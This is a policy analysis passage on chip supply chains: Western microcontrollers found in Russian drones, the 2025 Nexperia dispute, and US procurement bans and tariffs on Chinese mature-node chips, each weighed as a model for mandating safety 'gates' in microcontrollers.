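|---|---|---|---|
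| Shahed type, 2023 | More than 60 | 38 | 11 |
| Shahed type, 2025 | More than 100 | 38 | 29 |
| Geran-4, August 2026 | 98 | 76 | 10 |
| Geran-5, September 2026 | 115 | 81 | 11 |

The Chinese share depends on whether one counts brands or places of manufacture. Vlasiuk said that the 2025 drone also had 19 Swiss-branded parts made in China and 13 Russian-branded parts, most of which were also made there. Adding these would bring the Chinese total to about 60 of the roughly 100 parts. Ukrainian intelligence may have counted this way when it put the Chinese share of a drone found in May 2025 at 60 to 65% (Romanenko, 2025, *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*). Some of the shift towards "Chinese" electronics may therefore involve Western vendors' own chips made in China.

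### How the chips got through

Vendors sell many of their chips through distributors, because most customers order too few to buy directly. A distributor may sell to a smaller distributor, an online shop or a circuit-board assembler, and any of these can resell surplus chips. According to Vlasiuk, Western parts usually reach Russia through three or four intermediaries. Hayes found no evidence that any manufacturer had exported weapons components directly to Russia since the invasion.

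In 2024, Conflict Armament Research traced two components from North Korean missiles to a European company, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's records listed three Chinese wholesalers as the customers, one of which had taken part in trade shows on the North Korean border since at least 2009. The investigators could not trace the parts any further.

A vendor usually knows less than these investigators did. One European manufacturer told them that its signal relay had many civilian uses, that it sold the relay through several distributors, and that it could not monitor resale. The company made the relay in bulk without individual serial numbers. A batch number can show which distributor received a consignment, but not which of that distributor's customers got a particular part.

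Russia's drones use too few microcontrollers to stand out in sales figures. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024. If each used ten microcontrollers, they would have needed at least 47,000. Production has grown since, but even a million microcontrollers a year, enough for 100,000 such drones, would be less than 0.003% of world shipments.

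Most of the trade now runs through places that do not apply the controls, especially mainland China and Hong Kong. Some chips reach Russia inside finished electronics. Shumlianskyi writes that Chinese companies build flight computers for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 to the Russian factory's requirements, using Western components. To keep its chips out of these computers, a vendor that refused every Russian order would also have to stop selling chips for them to Chinese electronics companies, which may have many ordinary customers.

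### Volume, price and delay

According to the KSE Institute's trade figures, Russia's imports of high-priority goods dropped by more than half in value for an extended period, although its arms industry needed more of them. Direct exports from coalition countries almost disappeared, and China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%.

Chips were harder to replace than most other goods. In 2021 Russia bought about $20 million of tier 1 chips a month from the Netherlands, its main supplier, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), an earlier edition of the same series. Hong Kong became the largest source after the invasion, but its monthly sales hardly made up for the Dutch ones. Hong Kong took over the coalition's former sales of processors and controllers, which suggests to Risinger and Hilgenstock that most of these chips may still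 be Western products.

These figures probably exaggerate the fall. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data in 2022, so the institute relies on other countries' export reports, and it found substantial underreporting when it checked them against Russian customs records. Earlier KSE figures showed imports of military components in the first nine months of 2023 down by only 9.1% from before the war, according to UBN, though the two estimates cover different categories and are not directly comparable.

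Prices rose most for goods from China. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese export-controlled goods became 87% more expensive for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China a premium of about 300% for high-priority goods, or four times what China's other customers paid. Across all suppliers, however, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on method. The premium on Chinese goods was smallest in tiers 1 and 2, which contain most of the electronics.

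Russia could pay four times the normal price for microcontrollers without adding much to the cost of a drone. Ten chips that normally cost $1 each would add $30 to a drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The Soviet Union paid at least double for smuggled technology and kept buying it.

Date codes put an upper limit on the delay, because a chip cannot have spent longer in transit than the time between its manufacture and the weapon's use. For several parts in the Geran-4, that limit was five or six months. Russian cruise missiles fired in May 2026 were only weeks old and contained Western parts from late 2025 and early 2026, according to ISW (2026), an American think tank that follows the war. But the codes come only from shipments that arrived, so they give no information about orders that failed or production lines that had to wait for a part.

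### How much the controls hurt

Supporters of the controls can point to more expensive parts, lower volumes and forced redesigns. *The Russian arms industry and sanctions* (Facon, 2026) finds that the industry has been resilient but faces higher costs, disrupted planning and foreign components that are sometimes of lower quality. Vlasiuk sees the growing share of Chinese parts in Shahed drones as a sign that pressure on suppliers works, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). He also told reporters that American efforts to cut off the supply of AI modules had probably kept Russia from using AI widely in those drones. If he is right, the controls have worked better on the drones' more advanced processors than on their simple controllers.

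The controls were most effective when the US threatened banks with sanctions. In 2023 India typically sold Russia $1 million to $10 million worth of tier 3.A electronics a month. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for sensitive goods. Sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of American sanctions on the banks. Banks are a better chokepoint than chip distributors because there are fewer of them and most need access to dollars.

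Critics reply that Russia's weapons output has grown anyway. Kuzio argues in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions* that its arms industry has expanded since 2022 by exploiting gaps in the sanctions and buying through intermediary states. Enforcement has also been weak. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed six corporate penalties totaling $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). In the same period, it fined Applied Materials and Cadence a combined $347 million over exports to China. Stricter enforcement of the export controls on Russia might have achieved more.

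Both sides can be right, because weapons need only a small part of a country's chips. A million microcontrollers at $4 each would cost $4 million. Before the war, Russia spent about $240 million a year on tier 1 chips from the Netherlands alone. If it could replace only a tenth of that supply, it would have $24 million worth of chips, six times the cost of those microcontrollers. Missiles also need more expensive chips, and civilian industry has to compete for the rest, so the controls could damage the economy considerably while leaving few drones short of a controller.

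Russia has also found some parts easier to replace than others. In a Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, Russian companies had made 29% of the components dated 2021 but 94% of those dated 2024. The Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO found that 78% of the microelectronics in the Iskander missile's navigation system were American. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* explains that Russia has replaced simpler products but still depends on foreign chips for precise signal processing. It recommends concentrating sanctions on the parts that particular weapons cannot do without. Most microcontrollers would be poor targets under that approach.

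### The duty to trace

Ukraine wants manufacturers to take responsibility for where their products end up. Vendors generally answer that they follow the law. When Yurchenko asked STMicroelectronics about the microcontroller in the Geran-4, the company replied that it had left Russia and had a global compliance programme, but it did not address the chip.

In September 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on American electronics in Russian weapons and held a hearing the same day, according to Shephard Media's *Russia is evading sanctions and purchasing US components for its arsenal*. The subcommittee had examined the export compliance of AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments.

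In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. Another group of Ukrainians later sued Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes networking equipment, over its alleged role in Russian battlefield communications. The law firm Littler writes in *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* that the Ubiquiti case may lead to more suits against technology companies. Plaintiffs in such cases have to connect a company's conduct to particular injuries, which is difficult when the product has changed hands several times.

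A tracing system could easily record the chips. Many larger microcontrollers already contain a unique number. If every microcontroller had a 96-bit number, the numbers for a year's worldwide production would take up about 430 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. But each distributor would have to report who bought which chips, and the system would lose track of a chip at the first reseller that lied or refused to take part.

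Pressure on distributors may work better than this suggests. Hayes reports that many traces, covering hundreds of supply chains and different manufacturers, led to a handful of large distributors. Governments could audit those companies closely. Smaller resellers could replace them, though perhaps with less stock and at higher prices.

### A gate instead of a ban

To enforce a ban on supplying Russia, a vendor has to know who ends up with each chip, and a leak of a few thousandths of a percent is enough to supply a drone factory. Requiring vendors to build a proof gate into every microcontroller would not depend on knowing the buyer. The microcontroller in the Geran-4 would have had the gate no matter how many intermediaries had handled it. Inspectors could also check compliance by buying chips from ordinary distributors and testing them, without tracking shipments.

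Russia's ability to change suppliers is still a problem. A gate would give evaders a reason to avoid the large vendors, and a simple motor controller is among the easiest parts to replace, for instance with a ten-cent Chinese RISC-V chip. Evaders could also stockpile. Russia's tier 1 imports from the Netherlands rose to $63 million in December 2021, about $43 million more than in a normal month. A tenth of the extra money would have bought more than two million microcontrollers at $2 each, enough for over 200,000 drones with ten each. Vendors would have to announce a gate well in advance so that customers could redesign their products, and evaders could use that time to redesign theirs.

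The vendors might not cooperate on a gate as they did on Russia. Leaving the Russian market cost most of them little, because coalition countries had sent only a tiny share of their exports of high-priority goods there. A gate would affect all their customers, including those in China, which is the world's largest market for car chips and where Infineon is the leading supplier. If Chinese carmakers distrusted a gate that Western governments had ordered, they would have another reason to buy domestic chips, and the five vendors' 80% share would shrink.

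A gate would also be less effective because vendors don't know how customers use their chips. The same microcontroller may run a washing machine or a drone's rotor, so the vendor cannot install the right safety specification at the factory. The machine's manufacturer would have to load it later, and a drone builder could load one that allowed everything. Even if a government required the gate to accept only specifications signed by an approved authority, a drone builder could copy a washing machine's signed specification, which has to let the motor spin, onto a smuggled chip. The gate could not detect this without trustworthy sensors or some other proof of which machine it was in.

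## The Nexperia dispute of 2025

A vendor can put a gate into its chips only if the factories that finish them follow its instructions. In October 2025 Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes very simple chips, lost control of the Chinese plant that packaged most of its products. Within weeks, a shortage of these parts, which cost about two cents each, had led Honda and Nissan to build fewer cars and the German parts supplier Bosch to cut factory working hours.

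### Two-cent parts

Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and was once a division of NXP. It mainly sells diodes, single transistors and logic chips. Diodes let current flow in only one direction, transistors switch it on and off, and logic chips combine a few signals according to a fixed rule. In an electric window, a transistor switches the motor's current and a diode absorbs the surge when the motor stops.

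Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) reports shipments of more than 110 billion products a year. Its 2024 revenue was $2.06 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026), so the average product sold for about 1.9 cents.

Nexperia does not look like a gatekeeper by market share. In 2025 it had 9.8% of its markets, as it defines them, which would add only 96 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, estimates that Nexperia had about 5% of the world market by revenue for discrete (single-function) silicon parts in cars, though a much higher share by number of parts. Mainland China provided 48% of Nexperia's revenue, so Nexperia's sales elsewhere were only about 5% of total sales in its markets.

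### From Hamburg to Dongguan

Nexperia made most of its wafers in its own fabs in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, it sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut them into chips, attached each chip to a metal frame, connected it, sealed it in plastic and tested it. Nexperia then sold the finished parts worldwide, so a German car factory might receive a part that had started in Hamburg and travelled to China and back.

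Hazarika, citing Nexperia's Chinese owner Wingtech, reports that Dongguan had 70% of Nexperia's capacity for finished products in mid-2025. All Nexperia's plants in mainland China together had about 80%, and the rest was in Malaysia and the Philippines.

### The Dutch order and the Chinese export block

Wingtech, an electronics company, has owned Nexperia since 2018. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, it extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by listed firms.

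The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. In its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Dutch government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Zhang was also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. Under the order, the minister could block or reverse company decisions, but Wingtech still owned the shares. The government told parliament in a letter that it had designed the order so that normal production and exports could, and had to, continue.

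On 1 October, other Nexperia directors took the company to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. Within a week the court had suspended Zhang and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. The minister's order played no role in the court's decision, according to Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, though many accounts describe the court's actions as part of a government takeover.

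China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese units and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts without a licence. The Dutch headquarters in Nijmegen still controlled the European fabs, although Li Xing, a professor in Guangdong, said the Dutch had "only" taken over "an office building", according to Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again?* (2025). On 29 October, the headquarters announced that it had stopped sending wafers directly to the packaging plant in Dongguan because the plant refused to pay for them. By then the Chinese units were ignoring instructions from headquarters and had told customers to pay into new bank accounts. The headquarters had wafers but too little packaging capacity, while the Dongguan plant had packaging capacity but too few wafers.

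### Why carmakers ran short

On 23 October, Hazarika expected substitution to be relatively straightforward. Infineon, Onsemi, STMicroelectronics and others sold equivalent parts that met the same industry standard, and distributors had some stock.

But many car factories could not use those parts immediately. A supplier that changes a transistor in a brake controller may have to retest the whole controller and get the carmaker's approval. Nexperia told Reuters that parts that seem identical can perform differently in a vehicle. For example, a transistor that switches slightly more slowly gives off more heat, which might matter in a cramped unit next to an engine. Suppliers also solder many Nexperia parts directly into power modules, so replacing one can mean changing the module. An industry source said testing and approval could take up to a year for Hella, a German supplier. Hella said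 that, wherever it could, it was using second sources it had already qualified.

Low prices had also made buyers careless. One European carmaker did not normally arrange alternatives because Nexperia's parts were so cheap and easy to get. Even Bosch, which bought €200 million worth a year, did not have enough alternatives at first. Toyota was better prepared because after the 2011 earthquake in Japan it had told its suppliers to stockpile several months' worth of chips.

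Honda's finance chief said the shortage would reduce the company's North American sales by 110,000 vehicles that financial year, WardsAuto reported. Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025) puts the cost of the production cuts at 150 billion yen. That is about $1 billion, nearly half of Nexperia's annual revenue, or about $9,000 per lost vehicle. If each vehicle contained 500 Nexperia parts at the average price, those parts would have cost a little over $9 per vehicle.

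At that price, a year's supply of Nexperia parts for the 3.34 million vehicles Honda still expected to sell would have cost about $31 million. But Honda could not have known which supplier would fail. If Nexperia made a tenth of the simple parts in Honda's cars, a year's stock of all the simple parts would have cost ten times as much. That is still less than a third of what Honda lost, but the stock would have tied up the money even in years without a crisis.

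### How long the shortage lasted

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October, China agreed to let exports resume and the United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year. Bosch, ZF, Aumovio and Hella had been days away from halting some production, according to Reuters. Honda expected its foreign plants to return to normal between 17 and 21 November. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it.

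The shortage continued because the two halves of Nexperia were still not working together. Large customers considered buying European wafers and sending them to Dongguan themselves, which sources described to Just Auto as a "short-term patch". In March 2026 the law firm CMS wrote in *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) that carmakers had found solutions, but gave no details. Nexperia's deliveries remained tight for months afterwards. It was July before the company could offer its customers more capacity each week, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026).

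These dates suggest that switching took weeks for a buyer with an approved second source and up to a year for a buyer without one. They do not give an average, and Honda's recovery may have come more from resumed exports than from new suppliers.

### Two supply chains in 2026

Each half of the company spent the following year replacing what the other half had supplied.

| | Dutch-run company | Chinese units |
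|---|---|---|
| Kept | Fabs in Hamburg and Manchester; packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines | Packaging in Dongguan and Wuxi |
| Lost | Most of its packaging | European wafers |
| Replacement | More packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines; outside partners | Larger wafers from Chinese fabs |

Spare floor space at the Malaysian and Philippine plants made expansion easier, according to Bits&Chips. 凤凰网's *中国安世独立后，荷兰安世如何填补70%产能缺口？* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, puts the cost of expanding in Malaysia at €300 million. The plant there had 3,300 employees in June and needed another 1,000. By October Nexperia had installed packaging capacity for about 55 billion parts a year in the two countries, half of what it used to ship, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). It had also signed a partnership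 with India's Tata Electronics. Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about 25% below the quarterly average for 2025, and losing the Chinese units had led to one-off charges of $1.18 billion.

Nexperia China says it took 330 days to rebuild its wafer supply for logic chips and MOSFETs, the transistors that switch power (DIGITIMES, *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026). This may overstate its progress, because the unit's head described output in July and August as "risk production", which starts before a manufacturer has finished proving a process (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

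TrendForce relayed a report that the most likely supplier was Wingtech's sister company WingSkySemi, which made about 30,000 wafers a month compared with Hamburg's 83,000. But WingSkySemi uses 12-inch wafers, which Nexperia China says yield 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as the eight-inch wafers it used before. WingSkySemi's monthly output would therefore equal 66,000 to 75,000 eight-inch wafers, enough to replace most of Hamburg's production if WingSkySemi made nothing else.

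The legal dispute has become harder to settle. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its measures in place. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. By November Nexperia was suing Wingtech and others in Amsterdam for $2 billion in damages, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Penalties could reach €300 million, according to Wingtech's account in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The Dutch court can fine Wingtech, but it cannot make the Dongguan plant follow orders from Nijmegen. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

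### Could a shortage enforce a rule on chips?

Chin (2025) argues in *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* that China gained this leverage through sustained investment in parts of mature-node manufacturing where Western capacity had eroded. The case supports only part of that argument. Nexperia's wafers mostly came from Europe, and China could block exports of the finished parts because the company had put 70% of its packaging in Dongguan. China's large mature-node capacity mattered later, when it helped the Dongguan plant operate without the European wafers.

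One advantage of the packaging stage for proof-gating is that a testing machine, unlike a lithography machine, could check whether each chip's gate gives the right answers. The testing machine already connects to every chip, and the check would add perhaps a second or two per chip. Diodes and single transistors cannot contain a gate because they have no processor or memory, but microcontrollers can, and they also go through packaging and a final test.

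The government would also have to trust the plant. Nexperia owned the Dongguan factory but announced that it could not guarantee the authenticity or quality of parts delivered from there after 13 October 2025. If the factory had been making gated microcontrollers, customers would have had the same doubts about the gates. Foreign inspectors might help, but only while the host government let them in. A rule about what chips contain also needs production to continue under the same conditions in both China and the Netherlands, and either country could stop production on its own.

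China limited its export exemption to chips for civilian use. It had not explained what counted as civilian, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. Customs officers can check a licence, but inspecting a transistor does not show whether it will be used in a car or a missile.

A gated microcontroller would be a new part, so carmakers would need months to qualify it and would press for permission to keep using the old one meanwhile. Once they had approved the gated part, the need to repeat those tests would discourage them from replacing it with an ungated one. This would help keep the gate in place in cars, where an official also has to approve the finished vehicle before sale, but it would not deter a drone builder who only needs to see whether the drone flies.

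The leverage in 2025 also depended on surprise. A shortage hurts most when buyers have no stock and no approved alternative, but vendors would have to announce a gate well in advance, which would give buyers time to build stock and approve alternatives. A gate would not affect cars already on the road. Using the leverage also weakened it, because both halves of Nexperia replaced much of what they had lost in about a year.

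## US procurement bans and tariffs on Chinese mature-node chips

A government that cannot control who makes a chip may still have some control over who buys it. In the United States, a 2022 law will stop federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies, and tariffs make Chinese mature-node chips more expensive for American importers. Neither measure concerns proof-gating, but a rule that machines must contain a certified gate would raise the same practical problem of finding out which chips are in a product.

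### The 2024 survey

In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, began a survey of how American companies obtain mature-node chips. The *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* covers 97 companies that put chips into their products, in industries such as defence, cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used about $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of world sales in 2023. BIS also questioned 22 chip suppliers. It counted a chip as Chinese if a foundry headquartered in China made the wafer in China, regardless of who designed the chip.

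Only 17% of the companies could say that their products contained no chips from Chinese foundries. Another 38% knew that some of their products did, and 44% could not tell. Products accounting for 66% of revenue contained or probably contained at least one such chip, and the companies had no basis for a guess about products accounting for another 11%. Yet Chinese foundries had made only about 2.8% of all the chips in these products, or 1.3% by value.

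These figures are compatible because most products contain so many chips. If each chip had an independent 2.8% chance of coming from a Chinese foundry, the probability that a product with *n* chips contained at least one would be

1 − 0.972^*n*

The chance that a product contains at least one Chinese chip reaches 66% at 38 chips. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so about 48 of them would be Chinese. The chances of each chip being Chinese are not really independent, since a manufacturer may buy millions of the same part, but the calculation shows how Chinese chips can be a small share of all chips and still end up in most products.

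The 2.8% estimate is uncertain because three large companies accounted for 80% of the Chinese chips that the survey identified, so an error by one of them could change the result considerably. However, answers did not differ much by how well companies knew their supply chains. Those with full knowledge put the Chinese share at 1.6% by value, and those with little knowledge put it at 1.1%. The share has probably risen since the survey, because China has kept adding mature-node capacity.

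### Why companies could not tell

When BIS (2024) published the survey results, Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. This was partly understandable. Many companies buy finished circuit boards, whose makers may treat the parts list as a trade secret, or buy chips through distributors that do not pass on manufacturing details. Taking a product apart may not help either, because a chip often has no visible feature that identifies the foundry. American or European firms designed virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey. An STMicroelectronics microcontroller, for example, could have come from the company's own fab or from Hua Hong in China.

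Makers of defence products also had trouble tracing their chips. When they knew or expected that a product contained Chinese-made chips, they could name the foundry for only 23% of those products. Chip vendors lose track of their chips after one or two distributors, and buyers have similar difficulty tracing chips back to their source.

Under any rule about a product's contents, small errors add up. Suppose a carmaker is 99% sure about the origin of each chip, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of being right about all 1,700 chips is 0.99^1700, or about one in 26 million. A proof-gating rule would be easier to follow because it would apply only to chips that can command an actuator. With 40 such microcontrollers, the same 99% certainty about each would give the carmaker a 67% chance of being right about all of them. To be 99% sure about the whole car, it would have to be 99.975%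 sure about each microcontroller. However, inspectors can test for a gate, which they cannot do for a chip's origin.

### The Section 5949 ban

The purchasing ban in Section 5949 of the defence act for the 2023 fiscal year takes effect on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing regulations, set out the details in a rule proposed in February, *Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The ban covers the Chinese foundry SMIC, the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the subsidiaries and affiliates of all three. The secretaries of defence and commerce can add other companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

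Hua Hong is not on the list, although SMIC and the Hua Hong Group together made 78% of the chips that the surveyed American suppliers ordered from Chinese foundries. A supplier could comply by moving an order from SMIC to Hua Hong, at least until one of the secretaries added Hua Hong.

The ban applies to purchases of any size and to chips as simple as a diode. For most purposes, it covers electronic products that contain a listed company's chips. For critical systems, mainly military and intelligence ones, it also covers products that work with products containing those chips. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone. If the drone contained an SMIC chip, an agency could not buy the station for a critical system, even if the station had no Chinese parts. A proof-gating rule could use a similar clause to stop agencies from buying control equipment for ungated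 machines.

### What a contractor has to find out

A company that wants to sell to the government would have to certify that it had made a "reasonable inquiry" and was not offering any banned chips, or disclose any it had found. It would start with its own records and public sources, such as manufacturers' websites. If these were not enough, it would have to require its direct suppliers to inquire and certify, and they might have to ask their own suppliers. For example, a drone maker might ask the company that built its flight controller, which might ask a distributor, which might ask the chip vendor. The vendor normally knows which foundry made the chip.

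No company in this chain has to commission an audit, and each may rely on its supplier's certificate unless it has reason to doubt it. Companies could therefore pass a false claim from near the bottom of the supply chain up to the government without anyone having examined a chip. The council considered requiring more evidence, such as a list of every hardware component, but decided that too few electronics companies used such lists and the cost would be too high. It left open requiring them later.

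The proposal instead relies on penalties for false statements and protection for companies that report problems, because without that protection they might prefer not to look. A contractor that discovered or suspected a banned chip after winning a contract would have to report it within 72 hours, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days. If another company had made the part, a prompt report would protect the contractor from civil liability. If the contractor had made it, it would also have to document a thorough effort to find and remove banned chips.

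### Exceptions and existing equipment

Agencies can keep equipment they own when the ban begins, and can buy spare parts with banned chips for the rest of the equipment's life. Commercial products with no available alternative get an extra year, until 23 December 2028. Most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, are exempt, but computing and telecommunications services are not.

Agency heads can also waive the ban for up to two years at a time if they find that no compliant product is available when needed at a reasonable price and that the waiver is unlikely to harm critical national security interests. Several cabinet secretaries and the director of national intelligence can grant waivers on national security grounds. The council describes waivers as a bridge to compliance, but agencies could renew them.

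The council accepted comments until 20 April 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The law sets the ban's starting date, so a late rule would give contractors less time to prepare without postponing the ban. In *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, the law firm Wiley advises contractors to start identifying banned chips and alternative suppliers before the rule is final.

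### Objections and costs

An earlier plan would have required much more tracing. In 2024 the council was considering whether to make contractors identify the companies and plants that had designed, made, packaged and tested each chip. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, objected that this information was commercially sensitive. A customer that was also a competitor might use it to find a supplier's outside design team and hire away its engineers. Some suppliers might stop selling to the government rather than share it.

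SIA also argued that the extra information would give the government no more assurance than a certificate, since both would depend on what suppliers said. A dishonest supplier can falsify either one, but a record that names a particular plant gives an investigator something to check. The 2026 proposal requires such details only when a company reports a banned chip, and only if the company knows them.

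The two sides also disagreed about the cost of replacing chips. The council first estimated an average of $10,000 for each non-compliant product. SIA replied that changing a chip's design or manufacturing process and qualifying it again can cost a semiconductor company between $100,000 and $10 million, and that qualifying an alternative for some complex products can take three to four years. The 2026 proposal has higher estimates, averaging $50,000 for a company that resells or uses a product and $325,000 for a manufacturer that has to redesign one.

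The council expects the rule to cost companies and the government a combined $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. It estimates that 45,900 contractors and 229,500 suppliers would have to make inquiries, but assumes that only 2,295 companies, equal to 5% of the contractors, would have to replace a product in the first year. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the BIS survey, which found that most products used in the defence industry probably contain at least one chip from a Chinese foundry.

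The difference is partly because the law names only one foundry and two memory makers. The council may also have been too optimistic, and it admits that it has little information about how many products would be affected. If half of the contractors had to replace one product each, the first-year replacement cost would rise from $115 million to about $1.15 billion. Many inquiries might also miss the banned chips, which would keep costs low but defeat the purpose of the rule.

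PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, complained that the proposal was too broad and did not define "reasonable inquiry" clearly enough. It also doubted that American chip production was growing fast enough to meet the deadline.

### The tariff on loose chips

Section 301 of the Trade Act allows the United States to put tariffs on a country's goods in response to unfair trade practices. Chinese chips already face a 50% tariff under this law. On 23 December 2025, after a year-long investigation, the US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) added a second tariff, initially set at 0%. Its rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that the Trade Representative must announce at least 30 days beforehand. The two tariffs add together, so importers will pay 50% until then and would pay 75% afterwards if the new rate were 25%.

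USTR investigated Chinese chips sold separately and those inside other products, including cars, medical devices and power equipment. But the tariff codes in its notice cover only silicon, wafers, separate chips and parts of chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association cites an estimate that the average vehicle contained $854 worth of chips in 2022. If 1.3% of that value came from Chinese foundries, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security survey, the vehicle would contain about $11.10 worth of Chinese-made chips. The tariff on those chips depends on how they enter the United States.

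| How the chips arrive | Chip tariff at 50% |
|---|---|
| Loose, after packaging in China | $5.55 |
| Loose, after packaging in Malaysia | Usually none |
| Inside control units assembled in Mexico | None |
| Inside a finished car from Japan | None |

Chips packaged in Malaysia usually escape the tariff because American customs officials have generally treated the place of packaging as a chip's country of origin, even when the wafer came from China. The control units and the finished car may be subject to other tariffs, but those do not depend on who made the chips. A 100% chip tariff would increase the first amount to $11.10 and leave the others at zero. It would also give manufacturers slightly more reason to assemble their electronics abroad.

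The government could tax the chips inside imported goods, but importers would have to declare where each chip came from. In the survey, 44% of companies could not say whether they used chips from Chinese foundries.

### Broader chip tariffs in 2026

The United States can also impose tariffs for national security reasons under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. The Department of Commerce (2025) announced an investigation that expressly included mature-node chips and products that contain chips. The tariff that followed in January 2026 was much narrower and does not cover a simple motor controller, for example. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) describes a 25% rate on certain advanced logic chips, with exceptions for seven uses, including data centres, consumer electronics and civilian industry. Because of the data-centre exception alone,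 $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with hardly any of the tariff paid, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

The administration was still working on a broader version in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies producing in the United States would not have to pay tariffs, but those that did not build there should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

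In late November the administration proposed separate tariffs on major trading partners, including China and the European Union, over alleged excess production (IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026)). 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, reports that the proposed tariffs leave out semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. The Section 232 tariff now in force applies only to advanced chips, so mature-node chips could escape both measures. Chinese chips imported on their own, rather than inside other products, would still face the 50% tariff under Section 301.

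### What a gate mandate could borrow

Supplier declarations would work better for gates than for a chip's origin, because a vendor knows whether its design includes a gate and could certify each model once for all its customers. In 2024, SIA similarly proposed a government website where suppliers could file one standard declaration, and standards for trusted chips to which companies could certify their products. It also suggested that independent assessors could check suppliers' processes, so that suppliers would not have to reveal trade secrets to customers. A proof-gating mandate could combine these ideas with random tests.

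The long lead time would also be useful. Congress passed the ban five years before it takes effect, longer than the three to four years that SIA says some replacements need. But regulators used up much of that time, and about a year before the deadline, contractors still had only a proposed rule. Vendors could not start designing a gate until it had a technical standard, so a government would have to finish the standard early.

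The government's buying power is harder to judge. In the BIS survey, 72% of the products had some use in government supply chains, but those supply chains used only 2.3% of the chips by value. Whether a federal mandate would spread to other customers depends on what it costs to make two versions of a product. Suppose a company sells 100,000 pumps a year, 3,000 of them to the government, and a gate adds $2 to each. Putting gates in the other 97,000 pumps would cost $194,000 a year. The company would probably do that if keeping a separate ungated version cost more, and otherwise put gates only in the government's pumps. It might also give up its government sales, especially if a redesign cost $325,000.

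Tariffs could help spread gates beyond government purchases. Lutnick's plan would exempt companies that produce in the United States, and a government could instead exempt products with certified gates. The tariff would have to apply to the finished machine, or manufacturers could avoid it by importing the chips already installed.

### What it could not borrow

A list of banned companies would help little, because the most reputable vendors also sell ungated microcontrollers. A mandate would instead need a list of approved chips and would have to reject all others. This would affect far more products than a ban on three Chinese companies.

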